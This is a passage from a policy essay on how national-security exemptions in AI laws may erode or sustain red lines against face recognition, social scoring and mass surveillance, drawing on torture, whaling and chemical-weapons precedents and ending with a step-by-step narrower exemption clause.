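- **Acceptance in words:** governments endorse the norm in treaties and public debate.
- **Third-party reaction:** states that are not directly involved object to a breach, or impose sanctions.
- **Compliance:** states consistently behave as the norm requires.
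- **Writing into law:** governments build the norm into their own laws and institutions.

A norm can do well on one sign and badly on another. When the International Criminal Court indicted Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, more than a hundred states belonged to the court and had a duty to arrest him. The law did not change, but much of Africa stopped reacting to breaches of it. Lesch and colleagues report that al-Bashir made more than 75 trips abroad after his indictment, and that only Botswana and Malawi officially threatened to arrest him.

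Compliance may be the most misleading sign of whether a red line still holds. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that compliance is not the best way to tell whether a norm is under challenge, and that claims of norm death are usually wrong. An intelligence service that breaks a rule and hides the breach is at least behaving as if the rule matters. Secrecy also makes such breaches impossible to count.

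*Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) recommends looking beyond governments to the beliefs, words and actions of ordinary people and organisations. This is sensible for AI, because campaigners and journalists have uncovered many of the known abuses. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), researchers have often reached competing conclusions because they assessed the robustness of norms in different ways.

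### A checklist

These tests can form a short checklist for any AI red line. The checklist cannot produce a score, but it makes it harder to mistake a brief embarrassment for the end of a norm.

1. Write down what the line forbids and whom it exempts. If that takes a page, governments will find it hard to agree on what counts as a breach.
2. Decide whether the exemption covers a situation or frees a whole class of users.
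3. Read what a government says when it crosses the line. If it denies the facts or claims an exception, it still accepts the rule.
4. Compare conduct with the rule, and count how often the state relies on the exemption.
5. Look for objections from other governments, especially friendly ones.
6. Check what governments have endorsed, and whether they defined the words.
7. Find the law that puts the line into effect, its penalties and any case in which someone enforced it.
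8. Ask who can settle a dispute about the exemption, and whether anyone ever has.

### How an exemption could wear down a ban

The argument that exemptions erode red lines depends on a chain of events:

1. A government exempts some of its agencies. They buy the equipment, train staff and come to depend on it, so the practice becomes normal.
2. Other governments cite the exemption when they want to do the same.
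3. Criticism loses force, because the exempting government can no longer say that no state may do this. It can say only that the other state's reasons are bad.
4. Governments stop objecting, and the ban binds only those who have no exemption to claim.

Suppose an EU ambassador complains that a foreign government scanned a peaceful protest. The foreign minister replies that the AI Act does not apply to national security, which the protest threatened. The ambassador can answer that a peaceful protest would not threaten national security as the EU Court of Justice defines it, but that definition does not bind the minister. They are now arguing about how dangerous the protesters were, and only the minister has the police files.

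Research on weapons gives some support to the first step. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe a 2018 study by Bode and Huelss, who showed that states can create norms about autonomous weapons by developing, testing and deploying the weapons without public debate. These norms can contradict principles that the same states have endorsed.

The later steps are less certain, and the best evidence on them comes from the ban on torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tortured suspected terrorists and reinterpreted its legal obligations so it could call this lawful. If a powerful state could erode a norm just by claiming an exemption, the ban should have been badly weakened.

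In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) tested this using the four signs of robustness. They found that American policy did not change global human rights trends but affected the conduct of states that had helped the United States, particularly those with weak legal protections at home. Lesch and colleagues also found that the American challenge did not spread to a larger group of states and eventually ended. Lesch has shown separately that the UN Committee against Torture, after finding two countries in breach, restated that the ban is absolute.

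The challenge to the International Criminal Court took the opposite course. African governments began by disputing particular cases, such as the warrant against al-Bashir. They asked the UN Security Council to suspend the investigations, but it did not. Some governments then began to reject the court itself as a colonial instrument, and in 2016 the African Union called on its members to leave, though only Burundi did.

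Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference to how the institutions handled complaints. African states had no credible way to get their objections heard, while the torture committee kept a discussion open. They present the two cases as illustrations that need further testing. If they are right, an exemption is most dangerous when nobody has the authority to rule on it, or when the body with that authority ignores complaints.

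The torture case is only partly reassuring for AI. The ban on torture allows no exceptions, most states had accepted it decades before, and a UN committee supervises it. The EU's ban on live identification is less than two years old and has included an exclusion since it was adopted.

### How an exemption could hold up a ban

Defenders of exemptions reply that the bans would not have been adopted without them. The negotiations on the AI Act support this to some extent. France and its allies fought so hard for the exclusion that the European Parliament probably had to accept some exemption for the state to get the law passed.

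However, this does not show that it had to accept this exclusion. Governments could have agreed to conditional exceptions for intelligence services as well as for the police. The Council of Europe's negotiators had such a draft for their AI convention, but chose the exclusion instead.

Another defence is that a stated exception makes a rule clearer. A government that relies on the exception admits that its conduct would otherwise have been wrong. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it confirms the rule rather than weakening it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann similarly suggest that an American breach of the torture ban might even strengthen the ban if the US justified the breach as a valid exemption, or if other states condemned it.

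A red line can survive an exception only if someone can check the exception's limits. The two exemptions to the ban on commercial whaling, for indigenous communities and for science, caused years of dispute. Around 2012, according to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, Japan was taking 424 whales a year under scientific permits, while Norway and Iceland openly hunted 516 for commerce. Japan took great care to argue that its hunt was legal, but critics thought the science was a pretext.

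In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan started a smaller programme, failed in 2018 to persuade other members of the International Whaling Commission to lift the ban on commercial whaling, and left the commission the next year. It has since hunted whales commercially in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

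This history supports arguments both for and against exemptions. The exemption kept Japan in the system for three decades, and during that time Japan argued on the system's terms. It also let Japan kill hundreds of whales a year under a ban, and Japan left once it could neither defend the exemption nor end the ban. By then several governments had begun disputing the ban's validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this partly on aggressive campaigning and threats of sanctions, and partly on the lack of a body that could settle disputes about the exemptions.

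### The chemical weapons exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest older parallel to an AI law with a police exemption. It took effect in 1997 and forbids states to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons. But it allows toxic chemicals for some purposes, such as "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", as long as the types and quantities suit the purpose.

The convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people and whose effects soon disappear. Police may use them at home, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Negotiators would have struggled to get a treaty without the exception for police, since police forces worldwide used tear gas. The United States also wanted to keep some military uses, so when the Senate approved the treaty, it required the president to certify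 that American forces could still use riot control agents in certain operations, such as some peacekeeping missions.

The exemption was clear about tear gas but did not say whether "law enforcement" also covered stronger chemicals. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building and then stormed it. The aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that acts on the central nervous system and can stop people breathing. The authorities did not tell doctors what the chemical was. LatestLY (2021), reporting a US State Department statement, gives the death toll as 129 hostages.

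Russia's health minister said that it had used nothing covered by the convention. Other governments protested little, partly because they sympathised with a state facing terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care badly. The ban did badly on the checklist's third-party reaction item, because a state had killed more than a hundred people with a toxic chemical and most governments did not call it a breach.

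Nineteen years later, in December 2021, the member states closed the gap by adopting a decision proposed by Australia, Switzerland and the United States, with 52 sponsors. According to *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, spraying such chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Devices specifically designed to spread them therefore count as chemical weapons.

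The OPCW's member states relied on its scientific advisers, who had explained why a drug that is safe in an operating theatre becomes dangerous when released into the air. Nobody can spread an aerosol evenly through a room, people react differently to the same dose, and the police need the drug to work quickly. The states did not change the rules on other permitted uses of the chemicals.

Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* reports that the vote was 85 to 10, with Russia among the opponents, and that those ten states may not feel bound. The other 98 of the 193 members abstained or did not vote. Russia's envoy complained that the decision contradicted the convention and did not name the banned chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere (TASS).

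In 2020 Russia had proposed another route, a long study of the terms followed by amendments to the convention (Dando, 2020). The terms did need defining, but a single state can block an amendment by voting against it, so this route would have given Russia a veto. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Russia was disputing the application of the norm, and it did not argue that states should be free to use chemical weapons. But its approach could have kept the gap open indefinitely.

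The early part of this history fits the erosion argument fairly well. A state used the exemption for something the exemption's negotiators had probably not foreseen, and criticism was weak. American officials also believed that other countries cited the law enforcement exemption to hide research on offensive weapons. That accusation is not proof, since it came from a rival government, but it persuaded enough states to act. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) acknowledged that the ban had "come under some pressure".

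The outcome better supports the defenders' argument. Nearly every state in the world joined the convention, and by 2021 its members had destroyed over 98% of their declared stockpiles (OPCW, 2021). They finished in 2023. The members also narrowed the exemption, and the treaty survived. Nobody can prove that fewer states would have joined without the exemption, but the American conditions make it likely.

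The case supports narrow exceptions more than exemptions in general. The undefined words "law enforcement" caused the trouble in Moscow. The part of the clause on tear gas was defined and linked to a ban on its use in war, so states could recognise a breach. In November 2024, for example, the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, and any government could see that it did not belong there.

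AI laws are in a weaker position than the chemical weapons ban was. States had condemned poison gas since the 1920s, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, a scientific board and a conference that can interpret the text by vote. No comparable body regularly reviews the security exclusions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

### What UNESCO's members agreed

The broadest statement against social scoring and mass surveillance is in the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in November 2021. It provides that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". That sentence has no exception for the police, the armed forces or intelligence services. The Recommendation addresses governments both as regulators and as users of AI.

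The recommendation is weak in other ways. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", and the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance uses "should". The principles define neither term, so a government can endorse the sentence and deny that it covers its own cameras. Another paragraph accepts limits on human rights that are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A government could cite that paragraph to defend large-scale surveillance, although it would have to give reasons.

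Experts from 102 member states took part in the negotiations, while the United States, which had left the agency, only observed (UNESCO, 2021). The United States rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the agency's 193 members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO did not name any country when she presented the ban (South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*).

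### Three AI red lines on the checklist

| | Live face recognition | Social scoring | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in words | Mainly the EU; many states openly use it | Very wide | Very wide, without an agreed meaning |
| Writing into law | Detailed in the EU, with three exceptions for police | Banned in the EU without exceptions; banned for most government bodies in Texas | Human rights rules on interception, but few bans by name |
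| Compliance | Hard to judge after less than two years | Depends on which scores count | Poor or unknown |
| Third-party reaction | Questions from Brussels about Italy and Hungary | Little to react to | Split |
| Usual dispute | Which searches the EU ban covers | Whether a given score is "social" | What counts as "mass" |
| Security exemption | EU exclusion | EU exclusion | Built into most surveillance law |

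Live face recognition is the easiest of the three to test, because the EU's rule is precise. Italy claims to have legislated within the exceptions, and Hungary would have to argue that its police compare images afterwards. Neither government has said the ban is wrong, so on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory these disputes need not weaken it. The ban's strength depends on whether the Commission or a court settles them. If Hungarian police identified marchers within minutes and neither body responded, other governments would learn that the ban on identification after "limited short delays" is unlikely to be enforced.

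Governments never agreed on a global red line against live identification, so the EU's exemptions did not break one. Outside the EU, there is hardly any norm against the practice. London's police publish figures on their scans as a success, and Hong Kong's police have promoted theirs. The EU's rule is a regional one that others may copy along with its exceptions, as Brazil's Senate has largely done.

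Of the three red lines, the one against social scoring has the most support in governments' public statements. No government defends the practice, and UNESCO's members, including China, accepted the sentence against it. This was easy because few governments think they do it. Even China's social credit system, which inspired much of the alarm, consists mostly of compliance files on companies and blacklists of people who ignore court judgments, though a few cities experimented with points for individual residents.

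Disputes are more likely over software that nobody calls social scoring. Amnesty International argued in 2024 that the systems Denmark uses to look for welfare fraud may amount to social scoring, and the Danish agency rejected this. A ruling either way would help define the ban. The EU damages its credibility more through trade than through exemptions, since a European company can legally sell scoring software abroad that it can't sell at home.

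The line against mass surveillance is the weakest of the three. Most governments condemn such surveillance, but many collect data in bulk. Even the European Court of Human Rights accepts bulk interception under safeguards. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it accepted the line but rejected a means of enforcing it.

Governments were divided over Xinjiang. In July 2019, 22 of them wrote to the president of the UN Human Rights Council to object to China's mass detentions and widespread surveillance there. Thirty-seven others sent a letter praising China's measures against terrorism and extremism. These governments accepted that a security purpose justified what China was doing, without arguing that mass surveillance is acceptable. An undefined security exemption can make a rule ineffective in the same way, even if no one disputes the rule.

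### Calls for global red lines

In September 2025, during the UN's annual meeting of world leaders, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Their examples include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organisers describe a red line as a ban on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The EU's ban on live identification would not qualify, because it allows exceptions.

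That same week, Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Since then, neither the UN talks on autonomous weapons nor the meeting between Trump and Xi has produced a binding agreement, and the deadline in the call is now less than a month away.

A red line without exceptions is clearer and easier to defend, but governments are least likely to accept one for tools that their own security services use. Agreement seems more likely on a ban that would not restrict intelligence services, such as one on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. For mass surveillance, the more realistic choice may be between a ban with a narrow, stated exception and a statement like UNESCO's, which has no exception but which governments can ignore.

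### Whether states cite each other's exemptions

The erosion argument depends on governments using one another's exemptions as an excuse, and there is some evidence from other fields that they do. In December 2001 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, said that new American security measures, including military tribunals, proved that Egypt had been right all along. In 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, a Chinese government body published a report on it that accused Washington of hypocrisy. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found a closer parallel in whaling, where Japan sought an exemption for its small coastal communities using the cultural and subsistence arguments behind the exemption for indigenous people.

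In these cases a government publicly cited another's conduct or exemption. This shows that the second step of the erosion argument can happen, but not that the cited example was the reason for the policy. Egypt had used military courts against civilians long before 2001, so the example Mubarak cited gave him an excuse for an existing practice.

Similar wording in two AI laws suggests copying, but it doesn't show that one government used the other's exemption to deflect criticism. The American claim about chemical research doesn't show this either, because the claim was that states cited the treaty's exemption, not each other's. Amnesty and its allies call the EU's exclusion a worrying precedent, but they are predicting how others will use it. The prediction is reasonable, given how readily Mubarak and the Chinese government used American examples, but it remains speculation until someone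 can point to a speech or document in which a government cites the exclusion.

The UN's periodic reviews of human rights are a good source of evidence. Each member state in turn answers questions and recommendations from the others, and the replies are public. A researcher could collect the exchanges about face recognition and surveillance since the AI Act passed and record how often a government replied that the EU exempts national security too. The researcher could also record whether the questioner raised the subject again at the next review.

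## How to write a narrower exemption

Undefined words caused much of the trouble over chemical weapons and whaling, and for years nobody settled what they meant. An AI law can define its terms and name someone to rule on their meaning. In the EU, this is mainly a job for national parliaments, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not stop them from setting rules for their own intelligence services.

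### A purpose, a body or both

An exemption can cover a purpose, such as national security, or a body, such as the intelligence service. An exemption for a purpose ends when the service starts doing something else, but the service itself describes its purpose. Anyone can check whether a law exempts a particular body, but the exemption then covers everything that body does.

An AI law that exempted MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, by name would also exempt its help with a drugs investigation, because MI5's *Law and Governance* lists support for the police against serious crime among its functions. Such cases would probably be common. In *Chapter 10*, on intelligence, of his 2015 review of British surveillance law, David Anderson noted that MI5 and the police pursue the same targets and have partly interchangeable capacities.

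Requiring both a named body and a defined purpose is safer but less flexible, because a new cyber-defence agency would have no exemption until parliament added it. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) proposed wording along these lines, which covered only systems that member states themselves used exclusively for national security. This would have excluded private contractors, whom the final Act includes. Security services buy much of their software, so a workable clause probably has to cover a contractor while it works for the service, as the Illinois biometric law does, but not when it sells to anyone else.

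### Defining national security

Governments have cited national security to keep software secret even when it has little to do with security. Tech Policy Press describes a Spanish program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. When the campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court did not order the code's release until 2025. Serbia's government gave the same reason for refusing its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. Neither government was relying on an AI law, but an AI law that exempts national security without defining it would make such refusals easier.

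The argument against defining "national security" is that threats change and a fixed list goes out of date. In January 1989, British MPs proposed amendments to define the threats that MI5 should counter, and one pointed to Australia's definition of foreign interference (Hansard, 1989). The law that Parliament passed that year leaves "national security" undefined but gives examples, including espionage, terrorism and actions intended to undermine parliamentary democracy by "political, industrial or violent means". A hostile minister could try to apply that last example to a strike.

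A definition can avoid both problems if it describes the harm instead of listing the methods. The EU Court of Justice defines national security this way and also requires concrete circumstances that point to the threat. Australian and Canadian intelligence laws usefully add that lawful protest is not by itself a security threat. Canada's law still covers protest that accompanies violence or spying, so the rule restricts an honest intelligence service very little.

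### Which duties to lift

Law professor Douwe Korff's *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022), written for ECNL, rejects any military exemption from the AI Act. Korff wanted military and dual-use systems to meet the duties for high-risk systems. He also wanted to ban any system that makes decisions significantly affecting people's rights if nobody can explain or challenge those decisions. He based the proposed ban on a 2022 Court of Justice judgment about airline passenger data.

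His argument is convincing for a system that puts people on a watchlist, because they can't contest a score that even the service doesn't understand. It is much less convincing for a missile defence system that has seconds to react. Governments that fought for the exclusion as hard as France did would not have accepted his proposal in full.

CINGO, the conference of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, offered the negotiators of the AI convention two milder options in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The first is to leave national security out of the text and let national courts weigh it case by case, which works only where the courts are strong. The second is to mention national security only as a ground for restricting particular rights, and to require that each restriction be set out in a clear law and be necessary and proportionate.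 A security service would then have to justify each duty it did not follow.

A detailed AI law can be more specific than a treaty, because most of its duties reveal nothing to outsiders:

| Duty | What outsiders would learn | Sensible rule for a security service |
|---|---|---|
| Test for errors and bias | Nothing, if people with security clearance do it | Keep |
| Train operators and check results | Nothing | Keep |
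| Record each use | Nothing until someone inspects the records | Keep, with cleared inspectors |
| Register the system | Which tools the service has | Use a confidential register |
| Publish the impact assessment | Methods and perhaps locations | Send it to the oversight body |
| Tell people that the system scanned them | That the service is interested in them | Delay, or drop where notice would defeat the purpose |

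The United States had rules of this kind for about nineteen months. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer religion from biometric data alone. Before an agency used AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist, it had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. A senior official could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, but had to give written reasons and could not delegate the decision. The framework is good evidence that officials thought such duties were compatible with secret work, but it doesn't show whether agencies complied.

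### Who authorises, and for how long

A minister, usually the home secretary, must sign warrants for MI5's most intrusive work before they go to a judicial commissioner for approval. The commissioners' office also audits and inspects MI5.

But MI5's own officers can authorise covert surveillance that the law does not class as intrusive, which normally includes watching someone in a public street. A legislator who copied the British system would therefore have to mention live face recognition expressly, or the security service might treat scanning faces in a street as ordinary watching.

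The authoriser does not have to be a judge. According to the Council of Europe's draft *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights prefers a judge but accepts another body that is independent of the service and has enough power to supervise it continuously. A judge who approves requests without checking the facts does not meet the standard. The law should therefore require the service to put checkable facts in its request, such as the size of the watchlist, the number of faces it expects to scan and the software's error rate.

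Services object that approval takes time. An emergency procedure mostly answers this objection if it sets deadlines for both the service and the authoriser. The AI Act sets a deadline for the police but not for the authoriser.

A time limit requires the service to show that the scanning is still useful, but unlimited renewals, as in the June draft of Italy's decree, defeat that purpose. A strict cap also has a drawback, since some spies take years to catch. It is better to cap how long the service can scan a particular place than how long the whole investigation can last.

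### A register the public cannot read

Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian campaign group, proposed that the government list every public-sector AI system, including those for national security, in a public register. The group had already built its own register. EDRi's *A blueprint for success* (2025) reports that it listed nine systems, with the developer and cost of each and whether anyone had assessed its effect on human rights. The group estimated that several dozen more were in use. The Government of Slovenia's *164th regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2025) records that in August 2025 ministers adopted a bill to implement the AI Act. By October the digital ministry had promised an official register and written it into amendments to that law.

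Welfare and tax software clearly belongs in a public register. If an intelligence service had to list its tools publicly, people under surveillance could use the register to avoid them, and the service would probably respond by describing the tools vaguely. A confidential register open to an oversight body would reduce both problems.

Under the American framework, agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact systems. They had to publish how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active, unclassified lists of any banned or high-impact uses they had added, and as much of their yearly oversight reports as secrecy allowed. The weakness was that the adviser, like the agencies, works for the president. A parliamentary committee or a commissioner would be a better recipient for the inventory.

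Confidential reports can also end up reaching hardly anyone. American presidents must report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may limit the report to eight senior members. After 180 days the president must inform the full committees or explain again in writing why not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could signal restraint, suggests abolishing the 180-day allowance and replacing the law's phrase "a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline. The rules for a register of AI systems should be just as precise about who reads it and when.

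### Unlawful results, borrowed systems and exports

If a service may keep what it gained from an unlawful scan, it has a reason to scan before getting authorisation. Danes je nov dan therefore wants national law to set out what police must do after authorisation is refused. A good deletion rule covers the images, the matches and anything derived from them, including software trained on the images. The disputed Italian clause does not clearly cover both images and matches. The American framework at least directed agencies to write policies for models trained on improperly obtained information.

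Deleting everything would also destroy the proof that the service broke the law, so the oversight body should keep one sealed copy, which the people in the images could use in court. If an unlawful scan reveals a bomb, the service should surely be able to use the result to save lives, but legislators can still forbid prosecutors to rely on it.

A rule on borrowed systems has to cover requesting results as well as operating the software, because American police have got around local bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. Korff argued that rules on the links between security agencies, companies and EU bodies such as Europol should prevent such evasion. A complete ban on receiving results would go too far, since a service cannot ignore a foreign partner's warning of an attack. The law can instead forbid requests and standing arrangements but let the service use an unsolicited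 tip if it records the tip and tells the oversight body.

An exemption clause can also limit exports by covering only the supplier's sale to the country's own service. The supplier must then comply with the whole law before selling the system to anyone else, at home or abroad. It will probably charge the service more, because it can't spread its costs over other customers, and foreign competitors may make the export sales instead. The rule can't replace export controls, because it wouldn't affect companies that never relied on the exemption.

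### Expiry and review

Lasting limits have to be in a statute, because a president can rescind a framework that is not. Donald Trump rescinded the American framework on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum contains no comparable list of banned uses and required checks. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a new policy, which should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their AI, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes, so suppliers are less able to set limits of their own.

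A statute can make its permissions expire. Since 2008, Congress has had to renew Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies, several times. In 2024 it extended the law for only two years and restricted the FBI's searches, but it also widened the range of companies that must cooperate. Renewal can therefore expand a power as well as limit it. The expiry date should apply only to the permission, because if the whole law lapsed, the safeguards would lapse too.

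### The security case against tighter wording

Trump's memorandum contains an official argument against rules like these. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and says that competitors use military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

The complaint about speed is partly justified. Suppliers release new models every few weeks, and a service that had to repeat a full assessment for each one would be stuck with old software. A short retest on the relevant task would usually be enough. British agencies similarly complained in 2023 that the warrant rules for bulk datasets made even public data too slow to use, for example in training AI. The next year parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but kept a role for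 judicial commissioners. The agencies were right about those rules, and parliament could change them without exempting the agencies from the whole law.

The memorandum is less persuasive as a case against outside oversight. It gives no example of an operation that the 2024 framework delayed, and it requires agencies to test and verify their AI systems anyway. The main disagreement is over who may see the results. Letting a cleared commissioner read a test report that already exists would not slow anyone down. The behaviour of rivals is a poor reason to lift limits on scanning a country's own citizens.

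### One clause rewritten in three steps

Suppose a country's AI law contains this exclusion:

> This law does not apply to AI systems used for national security purposes, whoever uses them.

An interior ministry can use a broad national security exemption to scan demonstrations, and a welfare office can use it to hide a benefits algorithm. Police can borrow the intelligence service's face recognition to look for burglars and call it a national security system.

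Step 1 names the user and defines the purpose:

> This law does not apply when the Security Service uses an AI system against an activity that could seriously destabilise the state or directly threaten its population. Specific facts must show that the threat is genuine, and present or foreseeable. Lawful protest alone is not such a threat.

The interior ministry and the welfare office lose the exemption because the clause does not name them. The Service can no longer treat a peaceful march as the threat. But it still decides alone whether its facts are good enough, and once it decides they are, none of the law applies, so it could use untested software. When the Service runs a search for the police, the police might also claim that the Service is the real user, though a burglary would not fit the definition. The burden on the Service is small. An officer has to write down the facts before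 an operation, and the Service has to stop scanning crowds in the hope of spotting someone of interest.

Step 2 adds another paragraph and changes the opening words of the clause from "This law does not apply" to "This law applies with the following changes":

> The Service need not publish information or notify the people concerned. It must enter each high-risk system in a register that the Commissioner can read. It may identify people in public places in real time only if the Commissioner, who is independent of the government, has approved the place, the dates and the watchlist. An approval lasts 15 days, and the Service may renew it twice for the same place. In an emergency the Service may start at once and apply within 24 hours. It must stop if the Commissioner has not agreed within a further 24 hours.

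The exclusion is now an exception with some relaxed duties. The Service must test its software and can scan one place for at most 45 days. Bans with no exceptions, such as the ban on social scoring, now apply to it too. The Commissioner still relies on the Service's own requests and register, so an officer who used a system without recording it might go unnoticed until an inspection.

This step places the greatest burden on the Service, which needs staff to test and document its systems and, after 45 days, would have to watch a threatened embassy without face recognition. A country that finds the 45-day limit too strict could allow more renewals and have the Commissioner inspect the site before each one.

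Step 3 deals with other bodies, unlawful results and the clause's future:

> The Service may not ask anyone for a result that it could not lawfully produce itself, and no other body may ask the Service for a result that the other body could not lawfully produce. If the Commissioner refuses approval, the Service must give the Commissioner a sealed copy of the images and matches and delete everything else it obtained from the scan. Only a person in the images may use the copy as evidence. A supplier must meet this law in full before it sells the system to anyone else, at home or abroad. The permission to identify people live ends after four years unless parliament renews it.

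Under the narrower exemption, the police can no longer borrow the system to look for burglars, and the Service gains nothing from scanning without approval. The supplier cannot sell an untested version to a foreign ministry. A foreign agency could still volunteer a name without a formal request, and a hint made in conversation would leave no record for the Commissioner to find. The Service may lose leads it can no longer ask for, and partners may share less if they fear the deletion rule will reach their own data.

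The effect of the four-year limit also depends on when parliament votes. If the vote follows a terrorist attack, parliament may well widen the permission, and no wording in the original clause can prevent that.
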